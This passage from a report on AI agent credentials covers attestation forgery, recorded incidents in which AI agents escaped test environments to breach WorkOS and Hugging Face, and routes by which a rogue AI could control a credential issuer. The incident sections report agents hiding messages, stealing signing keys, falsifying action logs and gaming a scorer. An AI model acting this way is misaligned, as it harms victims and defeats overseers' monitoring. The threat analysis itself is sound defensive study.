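Intel and AMD gave nearly the same answer to all three attacks. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption isn't meant to protect against attacks with physical access, and that it would not list either one in the public register of vulnerabilities. It suggested a stronger encryption mode on newer processors, which can help against Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on the DDR5 attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it couldn't change the encryption on existing chips with an update.

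For a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, this is a fairly reasonable answer, because the provider guards its buildings and would lose a great deal if its staff tampered with customers' machines. But a verifier that admits strangers' agents lacks that protection, since an operator who wants to deceive it may own the server and keep it on their own premises. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain systems that let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation. An open web of AI agents would resemble those systems more than a guarded data centre.

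Intel advises verifiers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and adds that owners can prove which machines they control. This is sensible, but it requires the verifier to know and trust the owner, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. *TEE Anchor* accepts the need for that trust and proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines alongside the chip maker.

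### Two attacks without touching the machine

Other researchers, at ETH Zurich, have forged AMD's reports using software alone. Their Fabricked attack lets a dishonest cloud host read protected memory and pass off an altered virtual machine as a trusted one. It worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers reported it in August 2025. AMD acknowledged the flaw and had released fixes for its main server processors by mid-December, four months before it published the details.

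Even after AMD's fix, a verifier such as a bank will keep accepting attestation reports from machines where the attack still works unless it raises the minimum firmware version it requires. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum to require for each processor. AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, which seems low for a bank that relies on the reports, though the attacker does need administrator rights on the host.

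Shen and Qin reported a more lasting problem in May 2026. On AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP, they extracted the root secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. To limit the damage from old flaws, AMD gives each firmware version its own key, and a chip running old firmware can't calculate the key for a newer version. But anyone with the root secret can calculate every key and so forge a report that shows the latest firmware.

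AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack begins with a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that AMD fixed the flaw in 2021 and that modern firmware isn't vulnerable. That reassures an owner who wants to keep intruders out, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the owner, because Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can reinstall old firmware on his own machine. Requiring the latest version doesn't help either, because the attacker can forge a report that shows it. Unless the bank refused all Milan processors, it would need other evidence about who runs the machine.

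### One key, many agents

Suppose the bank's approved agent runs a model that won't pay new recipients without a second confirmation. A dishonest operator would rather use a model that pays them without one. He owns a server of an affected type and has extracted its key. He can also calculate the approved measurement from his copy of the approved software.

He runs his own model on an ordinary computer. When the bank asks for attestation, a program writes a report containing the approved measurement and signs it with the extracted key. The bank may include a fresh random number in its request to stop anyone from reusing an old report, but the program can sign that too. The bank's verification service finds a genuine chip, up-to-date firmware and a measurement on its list, so the bank admits the agent. The service has worked as designed, and nobody has broken into the bank or the chip maker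 or tampered with the list.

The signature doesn't limit how many agents can do this with the same key, so in practice the limit depends on whether anyone counts them. An attestation key normally belongs to one chip, so a verifier can count how many agents seem to be running on it. If the bank saw 5,000 agents on a single server, it should become suspicious.

The operator can avoid that by spreading his agents out. For illustration, suppose one server could plausibly run 100 agents, and he sends 50 to each of 200 services. He then has 10,000 agents on one key, but each service sees only half the number that one server could run. This works as long as services don't share their counts. A verification service that handled reports for many sites could add up the counts, but it would become another central body that everyone has to trust. If a cloud company used one signing key across many servers,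 even the total would reveal little.

Some systems are designed to keep the same key on all their machines. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose currency was worth about $57 million and which kept the same master key on every machine that validated transactions. By breaking the protection on one machine, they obtained the key for the whole network. An agent service that gave all its agents a common key would have the same weakness.

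Nobody knows how long a forged agent would go unnoticed, because the published cases are researchers' demonstrations. Outsiders would have little evidence, since an attestation report, unlike a website certificate, can pass directly from the agent to the verifier without appearing in any public log. The most likely clue would be the agent's behaviour, such as a payment that the approved model would have refused. If investigators traced that payment to a particular chip, verifiers could refuse the chip's key and shut out every agent that used it, but the operator could then buy another server of the same type.

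## Could a rogue AI gain control of an issuer?

Wherever investigators could identify who attacked the issuers described so far, the attackers were people. No public report describes a rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of its developer and operator, taking over a body that issues credentials to the public. In two cases from 2026, however, AI agents broke into companies without being told to, and one of those companies was a login provider.

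### An escaped agent at WorkOS

The closest case on record to an AI breaking into an issuer of agent credentials happened at WorkOS, an American company. WorkOS sells login services that other firms build into their products, as well as registration and sign-in for AI agents. On 30 October 2026, its staff noticed an unusually large number of queries to the customer database and traced them to an internal tool that the sales teams use to look up accounts. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the queries came from an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment.

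The researcher was running tests with ARTEX, a program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The agent first got into the WorkOS tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS took the tool off the public internet that day, and by 31 October it had secured the tool's login and replaced the credentials of the services connected to it. It announced the breach on 2 November. The researcher then contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility, and by 5 November an independent forensics firm had confirmed the link.

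WorkOS gives four causes:

- The tool was open to the internet, although only employees should have been able to reach it.
- It accepted a weak credential that developers had meant for use on their own machines. The credential was predictable, so the agent could log in once it had found the tool.
- Nothing limited the number of requests, so the agent could collect records quickly.
- WorkOS's monitoring missed the agent for five days. An employee noticed the heavy use only after the bulk copying had ended.

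The company had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger protection, but not this one.

The agent obtained contact details, account histories, information about how customers use WorkOS, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack messages. WorkOS found that the agent reached only data from its sales and support systems, and the forensics firm agreed. If they are right, the agent never got into the service that logs people in.

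The firm compared the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs, which is good evidence that this agent made the requests. The only evidence that the data was deleted is the researcher's word. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, nobody has made public how the agent got out of its test environment. The report also concludes that the case doesn't show an AI with goals of its own, which seems right, because ARTEX agents look for weak systems and get into them, and this one did its ordinary work on the wrong target.

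### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage.

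Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they had found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages that they all used, and then a way to reach the internet through it.

OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI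 models also compromised credentials on other platforms*.

OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the test's solutions. METR's investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. METR's explanation fits this better, since stolen answers would have been no more useful to the agents than the ones they already had. The investigators drew on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but they had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and they say these tools are often unreliable. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and controlling Hugging Face's servers was a means of doing so.

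Credentials mattered at almost every stage of the attack, which began with 14 Hugging Face user credentials that somebody had left in a public dataset. One agent found them on 10 July, checked that they worked and posted them on the message board. The agents combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers, where they found more credentials, including some for its private network and source code. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of a server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

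The credentials would not have been enough without the software flaws. A narrow credential limited an agent's access even after a flaw let it in. One agent on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a credential that covered a single server, and Hugging Face's systems blocked it when it tried to look further.

The agents were rogue in that they acted outside OpenAI's control for days, though they still ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when its staff shut them down. Preliminary results from OpenAI's own later tests suggest that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used in the company's commercial products. This is some reassurance about those products, but not about a model run without such settings.

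### AI tools that people directed

The agent at WorkOS used ARTEX, a tool that criminals and spies had already adopted. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Attackers began using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Autumn-27 later closed the project, but by then people had copied the code more than 12,000 times.

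In November, Microsoft described an agent that searched GitHub for client secrets, which are passwords that programs use to log in to other services. Developers sometimes publish them by mistake. The agent found one and used it to log in to Entra ID as that secret's program. Five minutes after starting the search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's customers store passwords and keys. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, some of the agent's requests failed, and it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

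The five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026). Accounts differ on which tool was used. Help Net Security treats the case as an ARTEX attack, but Cybersecurity360's Italian article *Artex* reports that Microsoft tied it only to AI attack tools in general.

Such an agent could find many leaked secrets. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting them, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code during 2025. More than 64 percent of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

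Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a larger theft that Google's researchers found. The attacker, probably after money, used an AI chatbot and a team of agents to plan, build and run it in under six hours. Without manual help, the agents stole thousands of credentials, solved technical problems as they came up and changed IP addresses. Google also found a separate server holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

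None of these was a rogue AI, because the agents did what their operators wanted. An agent can work alone for hours and still be under its operator's control. In a campaign that Amazon uncovered, the operators gave the agents a fixed order of countries to target and told them to leave mainland China alone, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The security company CrowdStrike tracked a group linked to China that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and found that a person steered the agents at key points.

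These attacks still show what AI agents can do once they have a goal, and a rogue AI could presumably do the same things for a goal nobody gave it. They don't show that an AI would choose to attack an issuer.

### Controlling issuance without holding the key

An intruder can control an issuer without stealing its signing key. DigiNotar's intruder did this by getting the company's servers to sign false certificates. Storm-0558, by contrast, had a copy of Microsoft's key and could sign tokens on its own computers.

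OpenAI's agents did both to the internal software store, which also issues the tokens that programs need to use it. On 26 June a flaw caused the store to sign an administrator token for the agents. They didn't have the signing key, so OpenAI could shut them out by rebuilding the store and blocking the faulty function, which it had done by 6 July. On 13 July agents broke in through a different flaw and copied the signing key. They could then make their own administrator tokens, which the store accepted.

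Six days later, on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found the copied key among files left over from the earlier attack and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. OpenAI's staff had not replaced the key because they did not yet know that anyone had taken it. A signing key is a short piece of data that one AI agent can leave for another, and the copy remains after somebody shuts down the agent that stole it. An agent that controls issuance without having a copy of the key loses that control when the issuer closes the way in.

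After an intruder has controlled issuance, the issuer can clean up by searching its records for false credentials and revoking them one by one, although DigiNotar showed that these records can be unreliable. False credentials made with a copied key leave no records at the issuer, so the only remedy is to retire the key, along with every genuine credential that depends on it.

At Hugging Face the agents also took signing material, forged a token with it, and used the token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Storm-0558 carried out the same kind of forgery on a much larger scale. Both signing keys belonged to companies' internal systems, so no AI is known to have held the key of an issuer that outside websites rely on.

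### Four routes to control

The table grades four routes. "Observed" means someone got control of an issuer's signing this way. "Partly observed" means someone got part of the way, or did it at another kind of company. "Conjectured" means there is no known case.

| Route | People | AI tools that people directed | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Observed | Partly observed | Partly observed |
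| Deceiving staff | Observed | Partly observed | Conjectured |
| Compromising a supplier | Partly observed | Partly observed | Partly observed |
| Using the issuer's own AI agents | Partly observed | Conjectured | Conjectured |

### Breaking in

Of the ways an AI acting on its own could gain control of an issuer, breaking in has the most evidence. An agent got into the login provider WorkOS, though only at its edge, and agents took token-signing keys at OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also found several previously unknown flaws in the software store, so fixing every publicly known flaw wouldn't have kept them out.

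People directing ARTEX have gone further into login systems. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, made more than 151,000 failed attempts to log in to Microsoft 365 accounts in one campaign. It got privileged access in less than three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports that Microsoft has also seen attackers add their own credential to an application and give it the Global Admin role. These attackers therefore controlled issuance inside one customer's part of Entra ID, but not Microsoft's whole service.

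A public certificate authority's issuing systems should be harder to reach than a sales tool with a guessable credential, but how much harder varies. Passing an audit doesn't show that an authority is secure, since DigiNotar passed its audits with a badly protected network. An AI that could try thousands of ways in at once would have an advantage over a human intruder against a company like that.

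### Deceiving staff

An issuer's employees have access that outsiders lack. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond Workday* describes attackers who pose as colleagues from HR or IT and ask for help with an account. The attacker who obtained certificates from DigiCert in 2026 also began with its support staff.

People have also used AI to deceive identity checks. Amazon found a campaign in which attackers fed live deepfakes, computer-generated video that imitates a real face, into the checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The campaign may not have fooled every exchange it targeted. The same method might work on an issuer that checks applicants by video, but it would only get the attacker a credential in someone else's name. To control the issuer, the attacker would have to deceive an employee who can change its systems.

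No AI is known to have set out to do this on its own. OpenAI's agents tried to mislead the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The data from WorkOS would still have been useful for doing this, because a caller who can quote last month's support conversation sounds like someone from the company. The list of support users that an intruder took from Okta in 2023 carried the same risk.

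### Compromising a supplier

Issuers buy software and services, and an intruder who controls a supplier may be able to get into its customers' systems. In 2025, thieves stole tokens that connected Drift, a marketing tool from Salesloft, to its customers' other systems. Someone tried to get into Okta with some of these tokens and failed, according to Okta's own account, *The Salesloft incident* (2025). In June 2026, a break-in at Klue, which supplies information for sales teams, exposed data that its customers kept on several connected platforms, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers.

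Storm-0940 used ARTEX in an attack of this kind on a backup service from ConnectWise, which makes software for IT companies. The group tried to log in to more than 2,250 organisations' areas on Microsoft's service. The security company Wiz has since seen the group target other software suppliers to reach their customers' data.

OpenAI's agents tried something similar without being instructed to. On 9 July one of them replaced a trusted package in the internal software store with one it controlled, aiming to run its own program on the machine it had to attack in the test. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substitute. If an issuer had installed such a package on its signing servers, the agent could have controlled issuance without having to breach the issuer's own defences. The agents also got out of OpenAI's closed environment through a supplier's product, the software store,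 which was made by JFrog.

### The issuer's own AI agents

An issuer might use AI agents to check applicants' documents or maintain its servers, though nobody seems to have counted how many issuers do. Such an agent would already have permission to approve applications or change systems, so an attacker who could influence it wouldn't need to break in, and any approvals it gave the attacker would look like normal work.

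The nearest evidence comes from companies that are not issuers. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* describes a weakness in a tool that runs Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, inside companies' automated software production. The agent read comments and requests posted by strangers, which under some conditions could have led it to disclose a secret key. In an example from METR, an attacker found an unprotected control page for an agent and asked the agent for its key to a paid AI service. The attacker then used the key for about three weeks, running up roughly $600,000 of usage.

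An agent that checks applicants would face the same problem, because it has to read documents that the applicants write. A rogue AI could apply for a credential and hide instructions to the checking agent in its application.

The issuer's own agent could also be the rogue AI. It might be given a task it couldn't complete, as OpenAI's agents were, and approve a false application or copy a key to get it done. Any AI with such a task and the necessary permissions could in principle do this, but there is no recorded case at an issuer.

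It is less clear whether a rogue AI could recruit agents that belong to someone else. On OpenAI's message board, one agent took charge of several projects and handed out hundreds of tasks. METR investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had worked on something that traced back to that agent. But those agents came from the same company, and most were stuck on impossible tasks in the same test, so cooperating helped them all. An issuer's agent would not have that shared interest as a reason to take orders from a stranger, although hidden instructions sometimes work on agents without it.

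### Keys that no program can reach

The root keys of certificate authorities are the hardest for an AI to get. A certificate authority (CA) normally keeps them offline, in hardware security modules built so that nobody can copy a key out in readable form. To use a root key, several employees, each with a separate smartcard or passcode, have to meet in a guarded room for a key ceremony. Since an AI can't insert a smartcard itself, it would have to deceive several people at once while they watch one another.

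There is some evidence that keeping a signing key offline works against a capable intruder. The only DigiNotar certificate authority that Fox-IT could clear was the one whose smartcard, according to DigiNotar, had stayed in a vault.

A ceremony protects the key from outsiders but not from a fault in the software it uses. eMudhra's ceremony in 2025 produced keys so weak that AI assistants reportedly recovered them too. eMudhra's employees made that mistake, but an AI that helped write the software for a ceremony could, in principle, introduce such a fault on purpose without being in the room. An issuer that didn't test the finished keys would miss it, though this scenario is conjecture.

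Most signing keys can't stay in a vault. An identity provider signs a token each time somebody logs in, and under Web Bot Auth an operator signs every request its agent makes. A CA's intermediate keys have to be available whenever a customer orders a certificate. A hardware module prevents an intruder from copying such a key, but the intruder can still control issuance by using the module to sign things, as DigiNotar's intruder did.

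### Staying in operation and staying unnoticed

A rogue AI also needs a computer to run on. OpenAI's agents depended on the company's computers. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but they then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere would have to pay for computing or steal it. Amazon's investigators saw agents come close to this between October and November 2026, when the agents used stolen AI service keys to get the computing they needed to steal more keys. People had set the campaign up, but the method would presumably also work without them.

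An intruder's need to stay unnoticed depends on what it wants. OpenAI's agents needed only hours to get what they wanted. An AI trying to control an issuer for months would have to be as careful as Storm-0558, which limited itself to a few targets.

The AI attack tools known so far are easy to notice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in a post that Help Net Security quoted in November, said that they "trade stealth for speed", because they send a lot of traffic and touch almost everything they find. It added that this may change once developers design such tools for stealth. Amazon's researchers uncovered one campaign because the agents sent records of their own work to decoy computers. The known cases probably make AI intruders look clumsier than they are, because undetected intrusions go unreported.

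OpenAI's agents did try to hide some of their actions, if only from the automatic scorer. METR found that some agents could make the record of their actions show a different command from the one they had run, and that about 7 percent of the records it examined contained small falsifications of this kind. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its own monitors use. The two findings may concern different logs, but an issuer that checked its AI agents only by reading the agents' own records would be relying on their honesty.

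Somebody also has to act on the warning. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The staff on call traced the activity, including the message board, to the ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

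## What would happen to the agent web after a major issuer was compromised?

Nobody has yet reported a break-in that gave an outsider control of a major issuer of agent credentials, so this section relies on older failures and some arithmetic. The damage would depend mostly on what the intruder obtained. A copied credential would let it impersonate one agent, while the signing key or the power to request credentials would let it impersonate many. The power to revoke credentials would let it shut out agents that had done nothing wrong. The harm would be greatest on a gated agent web, where sites require agents to present credentials. On today's web, where most requests carry no signature, an impostor gains less from a false credential, and an honest agent loses less when sites stop accepting its real one.

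### A copied credential

A rogue AI that copies an agent's credential can do whatever sites let that agent do. If it copied the travel assistant's credential and made fraudulent bookings, the railway's records would list them under the travel company's name, and the company would be blamed and perhaps blocked. The Okta break-in worked this way, since each copied session token gave the intruder one person's access.

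Many agents sometimes share one credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite findings that 45.6 percent of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and that only 21.9 percent treat agents as separate identities. Blocking a shared key stops every honest agent that uses it, so an operator has a reason to hesitate. A rogue AI could also run many copies of itself on one key.

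The exposure, meaning the time during which verifiers accept the impostor, is the shorter of two periods:

exposure = min(remaining lifetime, time to detect + time to block)

Suppose the credential has 30 days left, the operator notices the theft after 10 days, and verifiers take another 12 hours to stop accepting it. The exposure is then 10.5 days. If the credential had only one day left when the AI copied it, the exposure would be at most one day, even if the operator never noticed. Short lifetimes therefore limit the exposure from copying, and they matter even more where verifiers don't check for revocation, because then only the expiry date stops the thief.

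### The power to request credentials

An intruder can also get an issuer to sign credentials without having the issuer's key, by taking over an account that approves applications or by operating the issuing software. The resulting credentials are genuine in every technical respect. A rogue AI could request one for an invented operator with no bad record, or one in the name of an operator that sites already trust. In the second case, the trusted operator would also be blamed for the AI's conduct.

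In the 2011 Comodo attack, the intruder used the account of a partner company that checked applicants and could request certificates. *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, an overview by the hosting company ITLDC, points out that browsers would have accepted all nine false certificates even though nobody stole Comodo's root key. DigiNotar's intruder could also obtain certificates that software would trust, as could the attacker who got code-signing certificates from DigiCert.

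How much such an intruder can request depends on how the issuer divides the work. On the blog Unmitigated Risk, Ryan Hurst, who did some consulting for DigiNotar in the 1990s, argues for separating the component that approves requests from the one that signs. The signing component would check the approver's evidence before each signature, so an intruder who controlled only the approver could not obtain types of certificate that the issuer's policy forbids. The intruder might still get ordinary certificates by faking the evidence about the applicant, and a rogue AI needs only an ordinary credential to pass as an ordinary agent.

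The exposure has an extra term here, because false credentials can outlast the break-in:

exposure = time to detect + time to close the access + min(full lifetime, time to find and block the false credentials)

A credential that the intruder obtains just before being shut out stays valid for its full lifetime. If credentials last a day, the false ones all expire within a day of the issuer shutting the intruder out, even if the issuer never works out which they were. DigiNotar never completed its list of false certificates, which would have mattered far less if its certificates had lasted only a day.

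### The signing key

Whoever has an issuer's signing key can make credentials on their own computer, in any number and with any dates. A rogue AI with the key could pass as any agent the issuer vouches for. It could spread its misconduct across thousands of honest operators' names and switch to another name when a site blocked one. The closest cases are Storm-0558's forged Microsoft tokens and eMudhra's weak keys, which an attacker would not have needed to steal.

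exposure = time to detect + time for verifiers to stop accepting the key

The credential's lifetime doesn't appear in this formula because a thief with the signing key can forge a new credential when the old one expires. Cutting lifetimes from a year to an hour would leave the exposure unchanged. An expiry date on the signing key helps, but only if somebody enforces it. Storm-0558 attacked with a key that Microsoft had meant to retire two years earlier.

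The issuer would also probably take longer to detect the compromise, since it has no record of credentials made elsewhere. It might first learn of the problem when an operator complains about conduct that doesn't appear in the issuer's logs.

Web Bot Auth limits this danger because each operator signs for itself, so a stolen key exposes only that operator. But some operators are large. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a vendor's guide, lists Amazon's AgentCore as signing agents' requests by default. A thief with AgentCore's service key could therefore pass as an agent of any customer who relies on it.

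### The power to revoke

Someone who can declare credentials invalid can shut out honest agents without forging anything. A rogue AI might do this to block agents that compete with it or monitor it, or to annoy site owners into turning off credential checks.

A revocation affects more agents the higher up the certificate chain it happens. In an article for its customers, DigiCert said it would revoke some of its own intermediate certificates in May 2026 while leaving the certificates beneath them active. Software would still treat the lower certificates as invalid. A single false revocation of an agent issuer's intermediate certificate could cut off every agent under it in the same way.

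A certificate authority signs its revocation lists, so a thief with the right key could presumably revoke certificates by signing a false list, though the thief would also have to get verifiers to fetch it.

None of the intruders at DigiNotar, Okta or Microsoft appears to have attacked customers like this. The closest precedent is something browser makers did on purpose. When Mozilla removed eMudhra's root, it cut off about 30,800 certificates that had nothing to do with the weak keys. The harm from a false revocation is an outage rather than an exposure:

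outage = time to detect + time to restore

Detection should be quick, because operators whose agents are refused will complain. Restoring access may take much longer if every agent needs a new credential.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An issuer vouches for 4 million agents, and a rogue AI copies the issuer's signing key. The issuer discovers the theft 30 days later. It can issue 50,000 new credentials an hour under a new key, so replacing all 4 million takes 80 hours.

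If verifiers stop trusting the old key at once, the impostors lose access after 30 days, but every honest agent also loses access until its replacement credential arrives. Honest agents wait 40 hours on average and 80 at most, losing 160 million agent-hours of access in total. If verifiers instead wait until the issuer has replaced every credential, no honest agent loses access, but the impostors have access for 33 days and 8 hours.

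Waiting 80 hours adds only 11 percent to the exposure, but those hours could be more dangerous than the earlier ones. For 30 days the AI had a reason to stay unnoticed. Once it learns that the key will soon stop working, it loses that reason and could use the remaining time to do everything it had held back. If the key were as easy to work out as eMudhra's, everyone else could forge credentials during those hours too.

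Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

| Agents | Theft discovered after | Reissued per hour | Longest outage if trust ends at once | Exposure if verifiers wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 30 days | 50,000 | 80 hours | 33.3 days |
| 4 million | 1 day | 50,000 | 80 hours | 4.3 days |
| 4 million | 30 days | 500,000 | 8 hours | 30.3 days |
| 4 million | 30 days | 5,000 | 33.3 days | 63.3 days |
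| 40,000 | 30 days | 50,000 | 48 minutes | 30 days |

When a compromise is discovered early, waiting increases the exposure by a larger proportion, from one day to more than four. A small issuer hardly has to choose, because it can replace everything in under an hour.

Short credential lifetimes help honest agents after an issuer's key is stolen, though they don't shorten the thief's access. An issuer whose credentials last one day already has to replace all 4 million every day, or about 167,000 an hour, so it could recover from the theft within a day. An issuer whose credentials last 90 days needs to replace only about 1,850 an hour and may never have built the capacity for more.

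The 80-hour estimate is probably too low, because it counts only the issuer's work. At 50,000 certificates an hour, eMudhra could have issued replacements for its 30,800 certificates in 37 minutes, but many customers were still replacing theirs in early November, about two weeks after Mozilla removed the root. They had to install the new certificates, and then eMudhra's second root failed as well. Operators of AI agents may have automated more of this work than eMudhra's customers had.

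The issuer also has to verify who is asking for a new credential. If it accepts the old credential as proof of identity, it will give a rogue AI a genuine new one. It could instead ask each agent to sign with the private key that matches the public key it had on record before the theft. That is safe only if the intruder couldn't change the records.

### Revoke everyone, or leave the impostors in?

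The industry's rules for website certificates favour revocation. In July 2026 the Greek authority HARICA found that it had issued certificates in breach of its own policy, and the rules gave it five calendar days to revoke them. Nobody had stolen a key, and the certificate holders had done nothing wrong. *Information on HARICA Incidents*, a notice from the Czech academic network CESNET, asked administrators to renew their certificates and warned that those who had already renewed after the first of two incidents would have to do so again.

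Authorities don't always revoke certificates on time. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* says that compliance failures at Entrust, a large certificate authority, led to "extremely delayed revocations". Sectigo competes with Entrust and was addressing Entrust's customers, so its wording may be harsh. But authorities do have a reason to delay, because their paying customers want their certificates to keep working and the people at risk from a bad certificate pay them nothing. An issuer of agent credentials would have the same reason.

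If the issuer's records have survived, a third option is to publish a list of genuine credentials and tell verifiers to refuse all others, which shuts out forgeries without cutting off honest agents. The list would have to include each credential's public key, because a forger can copy a name or a serial number. DigiNotar tried something similar with its status server, but the intruder had controlled the records the server relied on.

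### When the check itself fails

A verifier that relies on a list also has to decide what to do when the list is unavailable. If it admits everyone, as browsers usually did in 2011, a rogue AI with a revoked credential could get in by knocking the status service offline. If it refuses everyone, the same attack would shut out every honest agent, giving the attacker much of the power to revoke without breaking into the issuer.

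Neither policy is right for every request. A railway might let an agent read timetables when the check fails but refuse to let it buy tickets. Meunier and Major's Web Bot Auth draft leaves the choice to the site, but says verifiers should remember a failed lookup for no more than five minutes, so that honest agents regain access soon after the service recovers.

On a gated web, many site owners might refuse every unverified agent. They would then all refuse the same agents at once because, according to the draft, an outage of one operator's directory affects every verifier whose stored copy expires during the outage. An issuer's status service would serve far more agents than one operator's directory, so its failure would have wider effects.

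People may also turn the checks off. iTnews reports that after the eMudhra disclosure, Cloudflare told its customers not to fix certificate errors by disabling verification. ITLDC gives a similar warning and lists what can break when a program no longer trusts an authority, including software updates, backups, payment connections and email. A site owner who is losing orders every hour may ignore these warnings and switch the check off to let legitimate agents back in, which would also let in a rogue AI without a credential.

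### Does size protect an issuer?

Through brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of the website certificates valid in January 2015. In January 2017, a post on Mozilla's public forum raised doubts about some of Symantec's certificates. Google's engineers found that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations trigger the issuing of certificates without proper oversight. During the investigation, the number of suspect certificates rose from 127 to at least 30,000. That figure counted certificates from an unreliable process, not known forgeries, and Symantec disputed how Google presented it.

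*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017), a post on Mozilla's forum, reproduces Google's reasons for not removing Symantec at once. Website owners would have had to find new suppliers without time to compare them, and some needed an authority that old devices recognised. Users would have seen so many errors that they might have learned to ignore security warnings. In Firefox data, Symantec's certificates accounted for 42 percent of certificate checks, though Google's engineers thought this figure greatly overstated the impact.

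Chrome therefore withdrew its trust in stages. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the schedule for website owners. In April 2018, Chrome would begin rejecting certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec had to start entering all its certificates in the public logs. In October 2018, 21 months after the first public report, it would reject the rest. The planners ruled out October 2017 as too soon, and avoided December and January because many companies freeze system changes then. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome carried out the plan in phases.

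Mozilla's Gervase Markham had proposed refusing the older certificates starting in December 2017. Acting before Google would have been riskier for Firefox, because users tend to blame the browser when only one shows an error. Site owners would face similar pressure after a failure at a large issuer of agent credentials. The first shop to refuse that issuer's agents would lose their business to shops that still let them in.

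Entrust also got time before Chrome stopped trusting its new certificates. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would refuse Entrust certificates issued after 31 October, a date Google moved to 11 November in a September update. Certificates issued by the cutoff would keep working until they expired. Google's reason was a six-year pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Writing for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) called the decision disappointing but said the company understood what had led to it.

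By contrast, browser makers removed DigiNotar's root within days and blocked eMudhra's weak intermediates within hours. This looks like one rule for the large and another for the small, but the failures were different too. Symantec and Entrust had been careless, whereas outsiders could make false certificates with the help of DigiNotar's servers or eMudhra's keys. Small authorities that misbehaved without losing control got gradual treatment as well:

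- WoSign issued certificates with false dates and hid its purchase of StartCom. Mozilla first refused new certificates from both and removed their roots later.
- TrustCor had links to a company whose software researchers described as spyware, but nobody found any false certificates. Mozilla refused new ones after November 2022 and let the old ones run out.

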